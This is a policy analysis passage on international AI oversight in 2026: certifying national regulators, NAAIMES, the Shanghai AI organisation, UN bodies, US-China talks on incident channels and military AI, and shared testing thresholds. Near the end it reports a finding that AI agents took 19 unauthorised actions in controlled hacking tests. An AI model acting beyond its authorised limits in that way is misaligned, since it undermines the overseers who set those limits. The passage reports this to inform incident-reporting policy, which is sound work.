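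A country could also comply only on paper. A regulator that has reported no violations may be very effective or may not be looking, and its files could be much the same in both cases. Auditors could ask the regulator to repeat some of its tests while they watched. Suppose it licensed 40 models in a year but tested only 30. If the auditors picked ten at random from the list of licensed models, they would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one untested model. This would catch a regulator that skipped tests but not one that was hiding a model, because the hidden model wouldn't be on the list.

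For this reason, jurisdictional certification suits countries with small AI industries better than it suits the two main rivals, the United States and China. It could bring dozens of governments up to a minimum standard at low cost. An agreement between the two rivals would still need inspectors who could enter data centres, including the military ones that the proposal leaves out.

### Bodies that already exist

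| Body | Legal basis | What it may inspect | Latest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAAIMES, the network of government testing institutes | A joint mission statement | Nothing without the developer's consent | Best-practice document on testing, July 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | An agreement between 29 governments | No announced powers | Signing ceremony, July 2026 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 | Nothing | First dialogue, scheduled for July 2026 |
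| ISO and IEC | Private associations based in Geneva | Nothing; other organisations certify | Standard for auditors of AI management systems, 2025 |
| US-China dialogue | Parallel statements by the two governments | Nothing | Understanding on military AI, November 2026 |

NAAIMES comes closest to having the skills of an inspectorate. Ten members founded it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its mandate is to coordinate research, develop shared testing methods and help more countries take part. No treaty binds the members, and none of them has to let another test a model on its territory.

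China doesn't belong to NAAIMES. Its nearest equivalent to the members' institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of research organisations. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. If a treaty adopted the network's methods, Chinese developers would have to pass tests that Chinese experts had not helped design.

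The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but developers cooperate with it voluntarily and it can't block a release. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head four days into the job because of previous work at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out President Trump's executive order.

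Asia Society finds that in both countries, the people who know how to test models are not the people who can give orders, and calls this the "expertise-authority gap." International bodies have a similar gap. NAAIMES has testers without authority, while the World AI Cooperation Organization has an agreement between governments but no established testers.

Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to set up an independent intergovernmental organisation based there, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. China presents the organisation as a response to the hopes of developing countries. The article does not mention inspections.

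The organisation may still gain a role in standards. When China proposed it in 2025, its foreign ministry hoped the organisation would help countries align their governance rules and technical standards. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping called for shared rules and standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If the members adopted common tests, Chinese standards could spread through much of the developing world. The United States is unlikely to join a body that China founded and hosts, so any inspectors the organisation might have wouldn't reach the leading American developers.

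The two United Nations bodies have wider membership and less power. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research every year without prescribing policy. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other participants together, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

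Trager and colleagues think scientific panels can inform minimum standards even though they don't monitor anyone. For example, the UN panel could estimate how fast algorithms are improving before governments argue about a compute threshold. The two governments would be less likely to distrust that estimate than one from Anthropic or a Chinese ministry.

The United States and China already write standards together in ISO and IEC. Each country votes through its national standards body, and both take part in the joint committee on AI. The two organisations don't inspect governments or companies, but IEC runs schemes in which testing laboratories review one another. Trager and colleagues note that IEC forbids countries in these schemes from repeating tests already done elsewhere, which stops them from using extra tests to keep out foreign products. Rivals could hardly accept that rule for frontier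 models, since each would want to repeat the other's most important tests.

ICAO, the aviation body, had no mandatory audits for its first half-century, so these organisations might also acquire inspectors later. But inspectors can enter American and Chinese data centres only if those two governments allow it. For now, talks between them matter more to the fifth premise than any of the multilateral bodies do.

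### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed (*China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, The Standard). The previous official dialogue was two years earlier, a gap Xiao (2026) called remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents it was causing (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

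The first session of the China-US dialogue on AI took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Xi visited Washington for a summit that ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The two governments then issued separate statements that set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that some experts saw progress in the working groups, although the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

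The American and Chinese statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. Both governments promise another exchange, on "super intelligence" by November in the American text and on AI in November in the Chinese text. The difference in terms may be harmless, since the White House is using Trump's preferred name for the technology. But a treaty would need a single definition, and "super intelligence" usually means something far more capable than most of the models that current rules cover.

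A more practical problem with the incident channel is that nobody has announced what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Seven weeks later, the public still didn't know who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

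Ahead of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the new dialogue would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The outcome he announced afterwards was about weapons. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Because these phrases differ in scope, an inspector couldn't tell whether a small drone strike was covered. Before this, the only concrete understanding on AI between the US and China was a 2024 promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, according to Asia Society. The two governments have announced no way of checking either promise.

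The choice of negotiators may matter as much as the leaders' intentions. Asia Society blames the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks mainly on the American side's reliance on generalist diplomats and security officials. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, remember the American delegation as technical and the Chinese one as political. Bessent leads the new talks, but the Treasury has a small staff and little experience with AI. Asia Society expects the talks to produce some technical exchanges and a few narrow confidence-building measures over a year or two, but no single treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

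### Whose standards would apply

Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, writes that when American officials or companies call a model such as Anthropic's Mythos dangerous, they rely mostly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer assessed the model alone or with others. Some institutions then get full access and others get none, and the split matches political alliances better than safety records. In Dong's view, terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make export controls look respectable.

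Dong describes the risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry as genuine, but complains that the same words are used both to describe a real risk and to justify shutting out a competitor, so a listener in Beijing can't tell which is meant. Dong also gives the American side of the argument, which is that an open promise of safety offers Washington little reassurance if outsiders can't check it.

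The events of 2026 support part of this criticism. The US government keeps its threshold for dangerous hacking ability secret, and after lifting its controls on Fable 5 it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. A Chinese developer couldn't comply with such a standard. But Chinese regulators also set their standards domestically, and several of the risk categories in their tests serve political control. American developers would have equally good reasons to reject those categories.

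The American government objects mainly to international bodies having any power over AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that such bodies had promoted burdensome rules and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". It also said that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He argued that progress depended on independent, sovereign nations rather than bureaucratic management.

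Trump repeated the objection in Shenzhen, where he opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes. On the same trip, he reached the understanding with Xi on military AI. His administration seems to find a promise to one rival easier to accept than a rule an organisation could interpret and change. Bessent said competition had nothing to do with the promise.

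Dong mostly objects to who writes the tests, while Washington mostly objects to who would enforce the results. If American and Chinese scientists wrote the tests together and each government sent its own inspectors, that might answer both objections. Dong proposes the scientific part, in which researchers from both countries and elsewhere would decide which abilities to test, what evidence to require before release, and how outsiders can check it without seeing weights or trade secrets. Dong expects people to keep arguing about where the red lines belong and where the test data comes from.

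### Could rival standards recognise each other?

Countries can keep different standards and still accept each other's inspections. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but that part of the agreement never took full effect. They revised it in 2017, and American officials finished assessing the regulators of all 28 EU countries in 2019, about two decades after the original agreement, even though the two sides were allies with fairly similar rules.

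For AI, the two governments would first have to show that their tests give the same results. They could start with models whose weights are public, so that neither side would have to reveal a secret. If an American and a Chinese test for hacking ability gave the same result on all of 59 such models, the governments could be 95% confident that the tests would match on at least 95% of similar models. The models would have to be close to the line between safe and dangerous, because any two tests will rate a very weak model as harmless.

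Recognising the other side's test still means trusting the other side to run it honestly. That is acceptable for a standard on how a company organises its work, where a false certificate does limited damage, but not for the test that decides whether a rival may release a powerful model. For that test, both sides would have to use the same method and share the evidence, and each would need a way to repeat the other's result.

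*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, argues that a common minimum is already emerging: a list of extreme risks, a compute threshold, testing before release, and rapid reporting of incidents.

The list is cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation would be the hardest for governments to agree on a definition of, since what one considers manipulation another often considers free speech. Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear dangers may be the easiest place to start, because neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have such weapons. Hacking is more sensitive, because the United States accuses China of attacking its infrastructure and stealing its companies' technology. Unfortunately, hacking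 is also what the American government has chosen to test for in its new classified process.

GCSP proposes a threshold band of about 10^26 to 10^27 operations, combined with unusually high capabilities. It cites South Korean rules and a Chinese framework that use figures close to 10^26. Better algorithms would soon make this band too high, and the article makes it conditional on reviews as algorithms improve. A band also leaves the status of a run at 3 × 10^26 operations unclear. The two countries need a common method of counting operations and a common schedule for revising the limit.

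The United States and China agree more on testing before release than on the conditions for that testing. The American process is voluntary and classified, while Chinese providers must assess their services before registering them. A common rule would have to specify how to run the tests and whether they also cover models that developers use internally for months before release.

Incident reporting looks like the easiest part to agree on. GCSP suggests a deadline of about 72 hours, the same as in New York's law, and a definition that includes stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, and behaviour outside intended limits. But the definition still needs a lot of drafting. According to Dong, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during controlled hacking tests, with no known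 harm. These were clearly behaviour outside intended limits, so one part of the definition would require someone to report all 19, even though the part on harmful cyberattacks would not require any reports.

The two governments could settle this without admitting inspectors or agreeing on what makes a model safe. They have already promised each other a channel for incidents, and its staff will need to know when to use it.
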